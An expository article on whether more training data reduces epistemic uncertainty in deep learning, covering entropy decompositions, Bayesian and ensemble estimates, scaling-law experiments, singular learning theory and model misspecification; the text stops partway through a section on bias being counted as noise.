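# Whether More Data Reduces Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning, and What Happens When Rare Events Stay Uncovered

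## What epistemic uncertainty is and how it is measured

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. In deep learning, it covers whatever a model has failed to learn about how its inputs relate to the outputs it must predict. Aleatoric uncertainty, by contrast, comes from randomness in the outcome itself. Textbooks and research papers commonly say that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Engineers rely on this claim when they decide whether to collect more data. It is hardest to assess for rare events, because a dataset may contain few or no examples of them.

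### Coins, cards and dice

The usual setting is supervised learning. A developer starts with a set of examples, each of which pairs an input (a photograph or yesterday's weather readings) with an output (the word "dog" or today's rainfall). A neural network is a long formula that turns an input into a prediction using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the predictions closer to the recorded outputs. The trained network then makes predictions for new inputs that have no recorded outputs. In a classification task, it returns a probability for each class.

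A fair coin toss is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty. A model with a complete and correct description of the coin would still give heads a probability of one half, and ten thousand more tosses would not help it predict the next one. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) treat the outcome y as drawn from a fixed probability distribution given an input x. They define aleatoric uncertainty as present whenever the variance of y given x is above zero, and count all remaining uncertainty about the prediction as epistemic.

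*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a deck of cards. The chance of drawing the ace of spades from a complete standard deck is 1/52. If the deck's composition is unknown, it may lack some cards, hold duplicates or jokers, or consist of several packs, so the probability itself is uncertain. Someone who repeatedly draws a card, replaces it and reshuffles will eventually know the composition very well but still be unable to predict the next card, so the example involves both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives a purer example of epistemic uncertainty, which is whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as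 of a coin toss, but can resolve the uncertainty by looking up the word in a dictionary.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the model can observe. A die roll looks random, but Gruber and colleagues point out that anyone who had measured its starting position and every rotation could predict it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the same effect in classification, where two classes that overlap on one measured feature may separate cleanly once a second feature is available. The extra feature lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because the larger problem takes more data to learn. This dependence has a limit in standard quantum mechanics, where no additional measurement would make radioactive decay predictable. For most practical purposes, though, one has to fix the inputs and outputs before asking which part of the uncertainty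 is epistemic.

### The claim that data remove it

The best-known form of the claim that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty comes from *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017), which defines epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". This makes reducibility part of the term's meaning. When Kendall and Gal summarise their experiments, however, they say that sufficient training data explain the uncertainty away, "but not for out-of-distribution data", meaning inputs unlike those in the training set.

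Manchingal and colleagues trace the main source of uncertainty in AI to a lack of data in both quantity and quality, where quality means "data fairly describing all regions of operation, including rare events". Their claim that collecting more data or information can reduce this uncertainty therefore includes a condition on coverage. The condition makes the claim easier to defend, but it is much harder to meet than a requirement for quantity alone. Ten times as many hours of motorway driving may contain nothing about flooded country lanes, and a developer who already had fair data on every rare event would have little of this uncertainty left to reduce.

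Defining epistemic uncertainty as the kind that data can remove also assumes the answer to a question that should be open, which is whether data can always remove it. It is safer to define epistemic uncertainty by its cause, as uncertainty due to missing knowledge about how inputs relate to outputs. Someone who knew the true relation would have none of it. Proof and experiment can then establish whether data remove it, and Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that sometimes they do not.

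### The posterior

Measuring missing knowledge requires some way to represent it, and Bayesian statistics supplies the usual one. Let θ stand for a network's weights and D for the training data. A prior, p(θ), assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights before any data arrive. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability that a network with those weights gives to the outputs actually recorded. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

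$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\, p(D \mid \theta)$$

Rescaling the result so that the probabilities add up to one gives the posterior, the probability distribution over possible models given the data. Little epistemic uncertainty remains about a prediction when nearly all of this probability lies on networks that agree on it, but if the probability is spread across networks that disagree, the data have not yet settled which of them is right.

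To predict the outcome y for a new input x, a Bayesian averages over all these networks, weighting each by its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

Averaging gives a usable prediction but doesn't show where the uncertainty came from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin. One observer is certain that the coin is fair, while another knows nothing about its bias and treats every value from "always tails" to "always heads" as equally probable. The averaged probability of heads is one half for both.

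### Splitting the entropy

Entropy recovers the distinction. It measures how unpredictable an outcome is: for outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. A fair coin flip has ln 2, or about 0.693, and the unit is the nat, the unit of information based on the natural logarithm. The standard decomposition of a prediction's total uncertainty, which Young also takes as a starting point, is

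$$\underbrace{H(y \mid x, D)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid D}\, H(y \mid x, \theta)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. To get the expected entropy, labelled aleatoric, researchers compute the entropy of each network's prediction as though that network were the true model, then average over the posterior. The difference between these two entropies is the mutual information between the outcome y and the weights, which researchers use to measure epistemic uncertainty. It is how much learning the true weights would reduce the uncertainty about y on average.

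A two-class problem shows how the formula works. Suppose a photograph contains either a dog or a cat, and the posterior spreads its probability evenly over many networks. If every network gives "dog" a probability of 50%, each individual prediction has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and so does the average. The mutual information is zero, because finding out which network is correct would change nothing. Now suppose instead that half the networks give "dog" 0% and the other half 100%. The averaged prediction is again 50%, with the same total entropy, but each individual network is certain, so the expected entropy is zero and all 0.693 nats are epistemic. Intermediate cases divide the same total in other proportions:

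| Probability of "dog" across the networks | Average | Total (nats) | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 0%, half 100% | 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Half 10%, half 90% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |

The even spread corresponds to a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Its epistemic share is only 0.193 nats, which may look surprisingly small. Most possible biases would leave the next toss fairly unpredictable even to someone who knew them, so knowing the bias would reduce uncertainty about that toss by only this amount on average. The measure concerns uncertainty about the outcome, so two networks with different weights and identical outputs add nothing to it.

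Developers can use the split to decide whether labelling an example would help. If all the networks predict 50% for this photograph, a label would not show which network is right. If half predict 0% and half predict 100%, one correct label rules out half of them. Active learning, in which developers choose the examples most worth paying a person to label, relies on this difference. When the output is a number instead of a class, variance can replace entropy. The total variance is then the average of the variances that the networks predict, plus the variance among their mean predictions.

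### How practitioners approximate it

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, since the rescaling step involves every possible setting of the weights, so practitioners use methods that require less computation. A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution and averages the predictions over weights sampled from those distributions. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through one network many times, switching off a different random set of units on each run, and uses the spread of the results as a measure of model uncertainty. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights.

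Dropout was already a common training technique before anyone used it to estimate uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) justified this use in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* by showing that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference. The method appealed to developers because they could get an uncertainty estimate from networks they already had. However, Kendall and Gal took 50 dropout samples per prediction and reported that this often made prediction 50 times slower.

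For an ensemble, the entropy split uses the members in place of the posterior. The entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions measures how much the members disagree. Many systems report this value as epistemic uncertainty, although it is an estimate and can be badly wrong.

### Training distribution, support and coverage

A posterior or an ensemble contains no evidence beyond the prior assumptions and the training data, so it matters where the data came from. The training distribution is the process that generates the training examples, including how often each kind of situation appears. For example, cameras on cars in one city over one summer record a lot of ordinary traffic, some rain and no snow. The support of the distribution is the set of situations it can produce, so snow is outside the support in this example.

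Coverage is how well the training examples represent every situation in which the model will have to work, so it depends on the intended use as well as on the data. The same summer recordings might cover a summer taxi service in that city well and a winter service in the mountains badly. A situation can also lie inside the support and still be absent from the dataset. If an overturned lorry appeared in one of every 100,000 hours of driving, a collection of 1,000 hours would have about a 1% chance of including one. A rare region is any set of situations with small or zero probability under the training distribution. The lorry and the snow both belong to rare regions, but more summer recordings from the same city would eventually help only with the lorry.

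The textbook chapter *Uncertainty* (Weytjens, 2025) gives an example of a model used outside the support of its training data. A classifier trained on thousands of correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs receives a picture of a camel and confidently classifies it as a cat or a dog. More photographs of cats and dogs would not help, because the training data would still contain no camels. Weytjens also notes that high epistemic uncertainty does not guarantee a wrong answer. If the true relation is a sine wave and the data do not cover part of it, some models may fill the gap correctly, but the available data cannot show which ones.

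### Four sources of missing knowledge

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026), a taxonomy written for physicists, divides epistemic uncertainty according to why a trained network might differ from the true relation between inputs and outputs.

Data variability arises because any dataset is finite. Even with perfect training, a different sample of the same size from the same distribution would have produced a somewhat different network. As the sample grows, such networks typically get closer to the best one in the model family, so this is the source of epistemic uncertainty that more (and more informative) data directly reduce.

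Training variability occurs even with a fixed dataset, because the random starting weights, the order of the examples and when training stops all affect the final network. Better optimisation reduces this variability, as does averaging several networks in an ensemble.

Model bias is the gap between the true relation and the best network in the chosen family. A family that does not contain the true relation is called misspecified, and even unlimited data and flawless training would not close this gap. To close it, a developer has to enlarge the family or revise its assumptions.

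Domain shift occurs when a model has to work on inputs or under conditions that differ from those behind its training data. Either the relation between inputs and outputs changes, as when a hospital replaces a scanner and the same reading no longer means the same thing, or the relation stays the same but inputs come from a region the training data did not cover. In both cases, as Haußmann and colleagues note, a larger sample from the original domain does not solve the problem, and the remedy is typically new data, recalibration or outside knowledge of the domain.

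These divisions are rough. Haußmann and colleagues call their scheme conceptual and warn that its parts are not strictly separable, since a larger dataset can make training more or less stable. Gruber and colleagues treat data production, including missing records and measurement errors, as a distinct source of uncertainty that a simple split into aleatoric and epistemic parts does not adequately capture.

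The usual measures also capture only some of these sources. A posterior assigns probability only to networks in the chosen family, so the mutual information computed from it does not measure how far that family is from the truth. When the members of a deep ensemble share the same dataset and design, as they often do, their differences come directly from training variability.

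## Why more data should shrink model uncertainty, and how fast it does

The claim that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty is the conclusion of an argument. Whether it applies to a particular network, dataset and use depends on six premises:

1. The model family contains the true relation between inputs and outputs, and the prior gives some probability to networks close to it. (See *When the limit lies in the model*.)
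2. The predictions are identifiable, so unlimited data from the given source would leave only one possible answer for each input that matters. (See *When the training data never reach a region*.)
3. The data come from the situations where people will need predictions. (See *When the training data never reach a region*.)
4. The examples are correct and independent of one another. (See *How faulty or unrepresentative data mislead a model*.)
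5. Inference is accurate, so the trained system ends up close to the posterior that Bayes' rule prescribes. (See *Whether a model's uncertainty estimate reveals the gap*.)
6. Someone can collect the amount of data needed. (See *How much data one rare event needs* and *Many kinds of rare event and the share never seen*.)

If all six conditions hold, epistemic uncertainty about the predictions that matter falls towards zero as examples accumulate, so a developer can make it as small as the task requires by collecting enough of them.

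Bayes' rule can compare two networks from the family, one of which matches the true relation. Each new example multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the recorded output. Some examples favour the wrong network by chance, but on average the logarithm of the ratio favours the true one by an amount called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. These logarithms add up across independent examples, so the log odds for the true network grow roughly in proportion to n, the number of examples, and the odds grow exponentially.

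Suppose a coin is fair and a rival model gives heads a probability of 60%. The divergence is about 0.02 nats per toss. A hundred tosses that split evenly give odds of about 8 to 1 against the rival, and a thousand give about 700 million to 1. If the rival gives heads 51% instead, the divergence is only 0.0002 nats per toss, and a thousand evenly split tosses give odds of just 1.2 to 1. For small gaps, the divergence shrinks with the square of the gap, so separating models ten times closer together takes about a hundred times as much data.

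The same calculation shows how the argument can fail. If no network in the family is true, the odds still grow, but in favour of whichever network is least wrong. If a developer accidentally includes every example ten times, Bayes' rule counts the copies as new evidence and the posterior becomes about three times too narrow. If two networks agree throughout the support of the training distribution and differ only outside it, the ratio is always one, so the odds never change. Young constructs a case in which the standard measure classifies all the uncertainty as epistemic, yet no amount of training data reduces it.

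### An unknown success rate

The simplest model with something to learn has one unknown number, such as the share of a courier's parcels that arrive on time. Start with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally probable. After s successes in n independent trials, the posterior has mean m = (s + 1)/(n + 2) and variance m(1 − m)/(n + 3). If half the trials succeed, m is one half and the standard deviation is

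$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n+3}}$$

| Trials (half succeed) | Standard deviation of the rate | Epistemic uncertainty about the next trial (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.0005 |

The last column is the mutual information between the next outcome and the unknown rate. Once n is well above 3, multiplying the number of trials by ten divides the standard deviation by about 3.2, and both the variance and the mutual information by about 10. Total uncertainty about the next parcel is 0.693 nats in every row, and after 1,000 trials nearly all of it is aleatoric.

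Even here, an individual example can raise epistemic uncertainty. After ten successes in ten trials, the standard deviation is 0.077. If the eleventh trial fails, it rises to 0.096, because the failure makes a wider range of rates plausible. Bayes' rule guarantees only that the variance will not rise on average over the outcomes the model considers possible. A well-functioning model can therefore become less certain after a surprising observation, and the increase is usually justified.

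### Many parameters at once

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem extends the pattern to models with any fixed number of parameters. Under certain conditions, as the number of independent examples, n, grows, the posterior approaches a bell curve centred on the parameter values that fit the data best, and the influence of the prior fades. The curve's variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

That rate comes from adding up Fisher information, which measures how sharply one example distinguishes neighbouring parameter values. A thousand independent examples carry a thousand times as much information as one, and the posterior variance is the inverse of the total.

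Every prediction then improves at the same rate, but not from the same starting level. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, work this out for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the input features to a noisy output. For one feature centred on zero, with standard deviation s in the training data, their formula for the epistemic part of the entropy at an input x reduces for large n to approximately

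$$\frac{(x/s)^2}{2n}$$

An input ten standard deviations from the centre therefore has a hundred times the epistemic uncertainty of an input one standard deviation away, and needs a hundred times as much data to reach the same level. The model can learn about such a distant input only because it assumes that the same straight line continues that far. If the line bends somewhere beyond the data, the formula still gives a small uncertainty that shrinks with more data, even though the prediction is wrong.

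### Why the theorem does not cover neural networks

The theorem's conditions include a model family that contains the true distribution, a fixed and finite number of parameters, and Fisher information that is positive in every direction, so that any small change to the parameters changes the predictions. Neural networks usually violate the last condition. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. More data can't determine weights that don't affect the output, so the posterior over the weights need not shrink to a point.

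More training data can make a network's weights more uncertain even as its predictions become less so. In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict properties of molecules, replacing the fixed weights of the last layer with probability distributions. When they raised the share of the available training data they used from 1% to 20%, the average standard deviation of those weights rose from 0.05 to 0.11, but the networks' errors and predictive uncertainty both fell. They found the same pattern in five other molecular datasets.

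The way the last layer makes a prediction explains this. The layer multiplies each internal feature zᵢ by a weight with standard deviation σᵢ and adds up the results, so the variance of the prediction is roughly the sum of zᵢ²σᵢ². With more data, the networks put more of their signal into features whose weights had small σᵢ, so the other weights could stay uncertain without adding much to that variance. When Choi and colleagues added penalties that disrupted this arrangement, predictive uncertainty rose. They used an approximate posterior that draws weights towards a wide prior, so some of the broadening in the weights may come from the method. Still, the spread of a network's predictions is a better measure of what it has learned than the spread of its weights.

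### Singular learning theory

A model is singular when its Fisher information vanishes in some direction. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the classical result for such models. Levine (2026) explains the theory through volume in *Math for AI safety*. If we draw a network's weights at random from the prior, the probability that the network comes within ε nats of the true relation shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ for small ε. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, and a small λ means that good settings of the weights are plentiful.

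In a regular model with d parameters, the good settings form a small ball around one point, and λ equals d/2. Levine contrasts this with a model that has two weights, a and b, and an error of a²b². Every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is perfect, so the good settings form a cross. Here λ is one half, the same as for a regular model with one parameter. In general, λ is at most d/2 and often much less. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) therefore treats λ as the correct count of a network's effective parameters.

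The theory's main result for prediction is that the expected excess loss after n examples is approximately

$$\frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Excess loss is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's averaged prediction, or how much worse the model does than someone who knew the true relation. The success-rate model is regular and has one parameter, so λ is one half, and λ/n at 1,000 trials gives the 0.0005 nats in the table above. For a network with a million weights and a million examples, the formula would give an excess loss of 0.5 nats if the model were regular (λ = 500,000) and 0.01 nats if λ were 10,000. Excess loss falls as 1/n in both cases, but the singular network needs one-fiftieth as much data to reach a given excess loss.

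This helps explain why networks with enormous numbers of weights can learn from datasets that look too small for them, but it does not prove that a particular trained network will improve at the rate λ/n. Levine assumes that the family contains the truth, and notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to gradient descent, the usual training method. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) adds that Watanabe's theory is inherently asymptotic, so it describes what happens as n grows without limit but not how large n must be. λ is also hard to compute for large networks. For these reasons, experiments are needed to find how fast their uncertainty falls in practice.

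### How estimated uncertainty changes with dataset size

Rosso and colleagues ran the broadest set of experiments on how uncertainty changes with the amount of data, n. They looked for power laws, in which uncertainty is proportional to n raised to a fixed exponent. An exponent of −1 would match the classical theory, −0.5 would mean halving the uncertainty takes four times the data, and zero would mean more data makes no difference. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

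For image classification, they trained ResNets and WideResNets, which slide small filters across an image, and vision transformers, which split the image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and a low-resolution version of ImageNet with 1.2 million images. They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles of five or ten networks, and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the posterior and which they applied to only the first one or two layers. In the main CIFAR experiments, they trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data. For dropout, they repeated each setting ten times with different subsets and starting weights.

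Estimated epistemic uncertainty usually fell along an approximately straight line, including on CIFAR-10 test photographs that had been blurred or otherwise corrupted. The exponent varied with the network, the method and the training settings. In a poster on the same work, Rosso and colleagues report that uncertainty fell fastest for deep ensembles, and conclude that even very large datasets typically leave it too large to neglect. However, four dataset sizes spanning only a factor of four are not enough to distinguish a power law from many other smooth curves, and extrapolating to a hundred times more data would go far beyond that range.

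One check on the theory tested a linear approximation of a small network, taken around its trained weights, on a simple two-class problem with 5 to 500 examples. The approximation's epistemic uncertainty approached the classical 1/n rate whatever the strength of the prior. This suggests that larger networks depart from 1/n because of the features that the approximation removes, or because of the methods used to estimate uncertainty, although the experiment does not separate the two.

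In one of two exceptions to the general pattern, estimated epistemic uncertainty rose as the dataset grew. This happened when Rosso and colleagues combined dropout with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. They suggest that the method steers training towards broad regions of weights that contain more diverse functions. If so, the rise reflects how the networks were trained and does not mean that adding photographs reduced what they had learned.

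The other exception was Phi-2, a language model from Microsoft. The team fine-tuned it (continued its training on a smaller, specialised dataset) using pairs of questions from the website Quora and a set of science questions. Estimated uncertainty stayed flat however many examples they used. They attribute this to the new examples being few compared with the vast amount of text in the model's original training. The estimate may be insensitive to new examples, so a developer who plans to fine-tune a large model could wrongly conclude from such a curve that more examples are useless.

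### What the estimates leave out

Researchers judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty partly by whether they fall as training data grows. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) describes this decline as a formal requirement for measures of epistemic uncertainty, and tests its own method by training on growing subsets of CIFAR-10. *JUCAL* (2026) reports a decline on all six of its datasets for one version of its method and on five for another, but warns that the measurements are noisy. Such tests can expose a poor estimate, but if researchers prefer methods that show a decline, the decline is not independent proof that more data has reduced what the model doesn't know.

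Another weakness of estimates from separately trained networks is that they can mostly reflect random choices made in training. According to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), changing the sample of training data on CIFAR-10 produced on average only 11% as much variability as changing those choices. Training a larger ensemble might therefore reduce the measured uncertainty more cheaply than collecting data would.

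True aleatoric uncertainty cannot depend on the size of the training set, yet in several of Rosso and colleagues' experiments its estimate fell as data were added, and in the CIFAR-100 dropout experiments it fell faster than the epistemic estimate. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) propose that this happens when all members of an ensemble lack the same information. They all give vague predictions, and because they don't disagree, the entropy split counts the resulting uncertainty as aleatoric. If they are right, Rosso and colleagues measured changes only in the epistemic uncertainty that appears as disagreement between members, and some of the rest was counted as aleatoric.

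Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained their own models to predict text one character at a time. Disagreement among these models changed little once the training text exceeded about 25 bytes per parameter. The models may have had little knowledge still missing, or they may all have had the same remaining gaps, and we can't determine which from disagreement alone.

### Measuring error against a known truth

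Measuring missing knowledge directly requires knowing the true probabilities. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) met this requirement by generating artificial images. They started from two real datasets, AFHQ (about 15,000 photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals) and ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. For each class, they trained a normalizing flow, a reversible network that turns random noise into images and gives the exact probability density of any image. They then froze the flows and used them to generate new images. With these densities, Bayes' rule gives the exact probability that a generated image belongs to each class.

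They trained ordinary classifiers on these pictures and split the loss into two parts. The aleatoric part is the entropy of the true class probabilities, which is 0.012 nats on AFHQ and about 0.10 nats on ImageNet. The epistemic part is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the classifier's. Because this measure doesn't rely on disagreement within an ensemble, it fully counts mistakes that the ensemble's members would share. The training and test pictures come from the same flows, so this setting favours the claim that more data helps.

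On AFHQ, epistemic uncertainty fell as a power law as the training set grew from 100 to 10,000 images, but the decline was very slow for most of the networks. The table lists the exponents without their minus signs, along with the corresponding change in epistemic uncertainty for a tenfold increase in data.

| Network | Exponent on AFHQ | Fall in error from ten times the data | Exponent on ImageNet |
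|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.039 | 9% | 0.019 |
| Vision transformer | 0.032 | 7% | 0.018 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.030 | 7% | 0.003 |
| Swin | 0.030 | 7% | 0.027 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.135 | 27% | Temporary rise |
| Classical 1/n rate | 1 | 90% | |

At an exponent of 0.039, halving the error would take about 50 million times as much data. Halving MobileNetV3's error would take about 170 times as much data, although that model started from a higher error.

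A separate comparison gave a more hopeful result for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Its epistemic error fell from 0.160 nats with 100 images to 0.033 with 10,000 and 0.026 with 40,000. The exponent is about 0.3, which means that halving the error takes roughly ten times the data. In the same comparison, a vision transformer's error fell only from 0.131 to 0.117 nats over the whole range and rose at some of the steps in between, so it is hard to describe as a power law. Because networks differ this much, an exponent measured on one is not a reliable basis for planning data collection for another.

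Khorasani and colleagues emphasise that epistemic error can keep shrinking after the total loss seems to have levelled off, because the fixed aleatoric part hides the improvement. A developer who stops collecting data when the loss curve flattens therefore risks stopping too soon. This masking does not describe ResNet-18 on AFHQ, where the remaining epistemic error was more than twice the aleatoric floor even with 40,000 pictures.

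On ImageNet, between about 2,000 and 10,000 training pictures, MobileNetV3's epistemic error spiked along with its total loss, and then resumed its decline. The other networks plateaued briefly in the same range. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 2,000 pictures is about two per class. The team suggests that MobileNetV3, which has a compressed design, first learns a brittle representation that looks better than it is, and must reorganise it when more varied pictures arrive. This is plausible but incomplete, because the team measured error against the true probabilities, so overconfidence in wrong answers should have raised that error from the start. Since the error fell again after the spike, a developer who doubles a small dataset and sees no improvement cannot conclude that more data won't help.

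The speed also depends on which examples are added. When Khorasani and colleagues added the ImageNet pictures with the highest true epistemic uncertainty, they needed 48% fewer labels to reach a middling level of performance than when they added those with the highest predictive entropy. Active learning aims for this kind of reduction, but true epistemic uncertainty is known only in an artificial world, so 48% is closer to an upper limit than to what a developer should expect.

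### Averages and rare situations

All of these curves plot an average over test examples, so common situations dominate them. Rosso and colleagues average the uncertainty over test images, Khorasani and colleagues average over generated pictures, and the λ/n formula is an average over inputs from the training distribution.

Suppose that one test example in a thousand shows a rare situation, and that ten times more data lowers epistemic uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.01 nats in the common situations but leaves it at 0.6 nats in the rare one. The average falls by 89%, from 0.1005 to 0.0106 nats. On a log-log plot the slope would be −0.98, almost exactly the classical rate, even though the model had learned nothing about the rare situation. Real measurements also show uneven progress. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that as language models grow, their disagreement shrinks more slowly on text that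 is hard to predict.

The average can also miss a rare situation, because the test set, like the training set, may contain no examples of it. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a situation that occurs once in every 100,000 images would probably not appear in it.

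## When the limit lies in the model

More data may not remove an error, even in situations the training set covers well. If the model family does not contain the true relation, the posterior still narrows, but around a wrong answer.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true relation is y = x² plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A developer knows the noise level but assumes the relation is a straight line. As examples accumulate, the fitted line approaches y = x − 1/6, which has the smallest average squared error of any straight line. This line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. At x = 1 it predicts 0.833, but the true average output is 1.

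With a wide prior, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.35/√n for the slope and 0.2/√n for the prediction at x = 1.

| Examples | Posterior standard deviation of the slope | Posterior standard deviation of the prediction at x = 1 | Typical error at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.0035 | 0.0020 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00035 | 0.00020 | 0.17 |

With a million examples, the truth lies more than 800 standard deviations from the prediction. The mutual information between the line's parameters and the outcome at x = 1 is about 2/n nats, so it shows the same 1/n decline that the classical theory predicts for a correct model.

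Changing the model family works much better here than collecting more data. If the developer adds an x² term, the typical error at x = 1 falls to about 0.03 with 100 examples. The flaw is also easy to find, because a plot of the prediction errors against x shows a clear curve. That check works only because the data include the inputs where the line fails.

### The best available wrong answer

The same thing happens in misspecified models generally. As n grows, the posterior shrinks to the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, which in the example is the line y = x − 1/6. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, credit this result to papers by Berk from 1966 and 1970. They extend it by showing that the posterior becomes a bell curve around that point, with variance that falls in proportion to 1/n, just as it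 would if the family were correct. The developer therefore can't tell that the family is wrong from the posterior's shape or the speed at which it narrows.

The theorem requires a single closest member. When several members are equally close, the behaviour is considerably more complicated.

The posterior can also have the wrong width. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, a model estimates an average from measurements that it assumes have a standard deviation of 1. Its 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the estimate. If the real standard deviation is 3, the model's interval contains the true average only about 49% of the time and should be three times as wide. If the real standard deviation is 0.5, the interval is twice as wide as it needs to be. More data narrow the model's interval and the correct one at the same rate, so the model's interval stays wrong by the same factor.

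The basic problem remains with a more flexible model family or with approximate inference. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that even in models with infinitely many parameters, the posterior concentrates near the members closest to the true distribution. Wang and Blei, in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, prove a similar result for variational Bayes, which replaces the exact posterior with the closest distribution of a simpler kind and needs little enough computation to be used on large models.

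The problem is severe in atomistic simulation, where physicists train fast surrogate models to imitate slow calculations of how atoms behave. These calculations have almost no random noise, and researchers can often generate far more examples than the surrogate has parameters. Swinburne and Perez (2024) point out in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* that standard Bayesian estimates of parameter uncertainty then vanish, even though misspecification is the main source of uncertainty. The error bars on the surrogate's predictions are therefore systematically too small.

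### Bias that passes for noise

A large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, but any network that a developer trains has a fixed size, so it may still have this problem. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) accept that flexible networks can make this approximation error vanish, but argue that a second kind of bias, estimation bias, remains. It comes from finite data and from regularisation, such as stopping training early so that a network does not fit the noise. Regularisation can also keep the network from fitting a real but complicated pattern.

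The expected loss can be split into three parts: noise in the outcome, bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction of many trained networks, and variance is how much individual networks differ from that average. Both bias and variance come from missing knowledge, but the usual epistemic estimate measures only variance, and the bias tends to end up in the aleatoric estimate.

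To see why, consider a network with two outputs, a predicted mean f̂(x) and a predicted noise variance σ̂²(x). For any given mean, the variance that minimises the standard loss is the average squared gap between the prediction and the recorded outputs. If f(x) is the true mean and σ²(x) the true noise variance, the network's noise estimate is on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2(x)] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x) - \hat f(x)\big)^2$$

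In the straight-line example, the true noise variance is 0.010 and the squared error at x = 1 is 0.028. A model that kept the same line but learned a separate noise level for each input would estimate a variance of 0.038 there, which is a standard deviation of 0.19, almost twice the true one. Anyone relying on this estimate would conclude that the outcome was very random and that nothing more could be learned about it.

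Jiménez and colleagues tested this with artificial data whose true mean and noise they knew. The true relation oscillated rapidly with almost no noise on the left of the input range, and was smooth but noisy on the right. They applied eight methods to datasets of 50, 100 and 500 examples. On the left, a deep ensemble of ten networks missed the true curve, overestimated the noise and gave a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For comparison, they trained 200 networks, using 20 fresh datasets with 10 random starts each, to measure the full variance due to both the dataset and the random start.

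| Average over test inputs | 100 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic variance reported by the deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Variance across fresh datasets and random starts | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Square of the ensemble's average bias | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| Error in the ensemble's estimate of the noise standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.122 |

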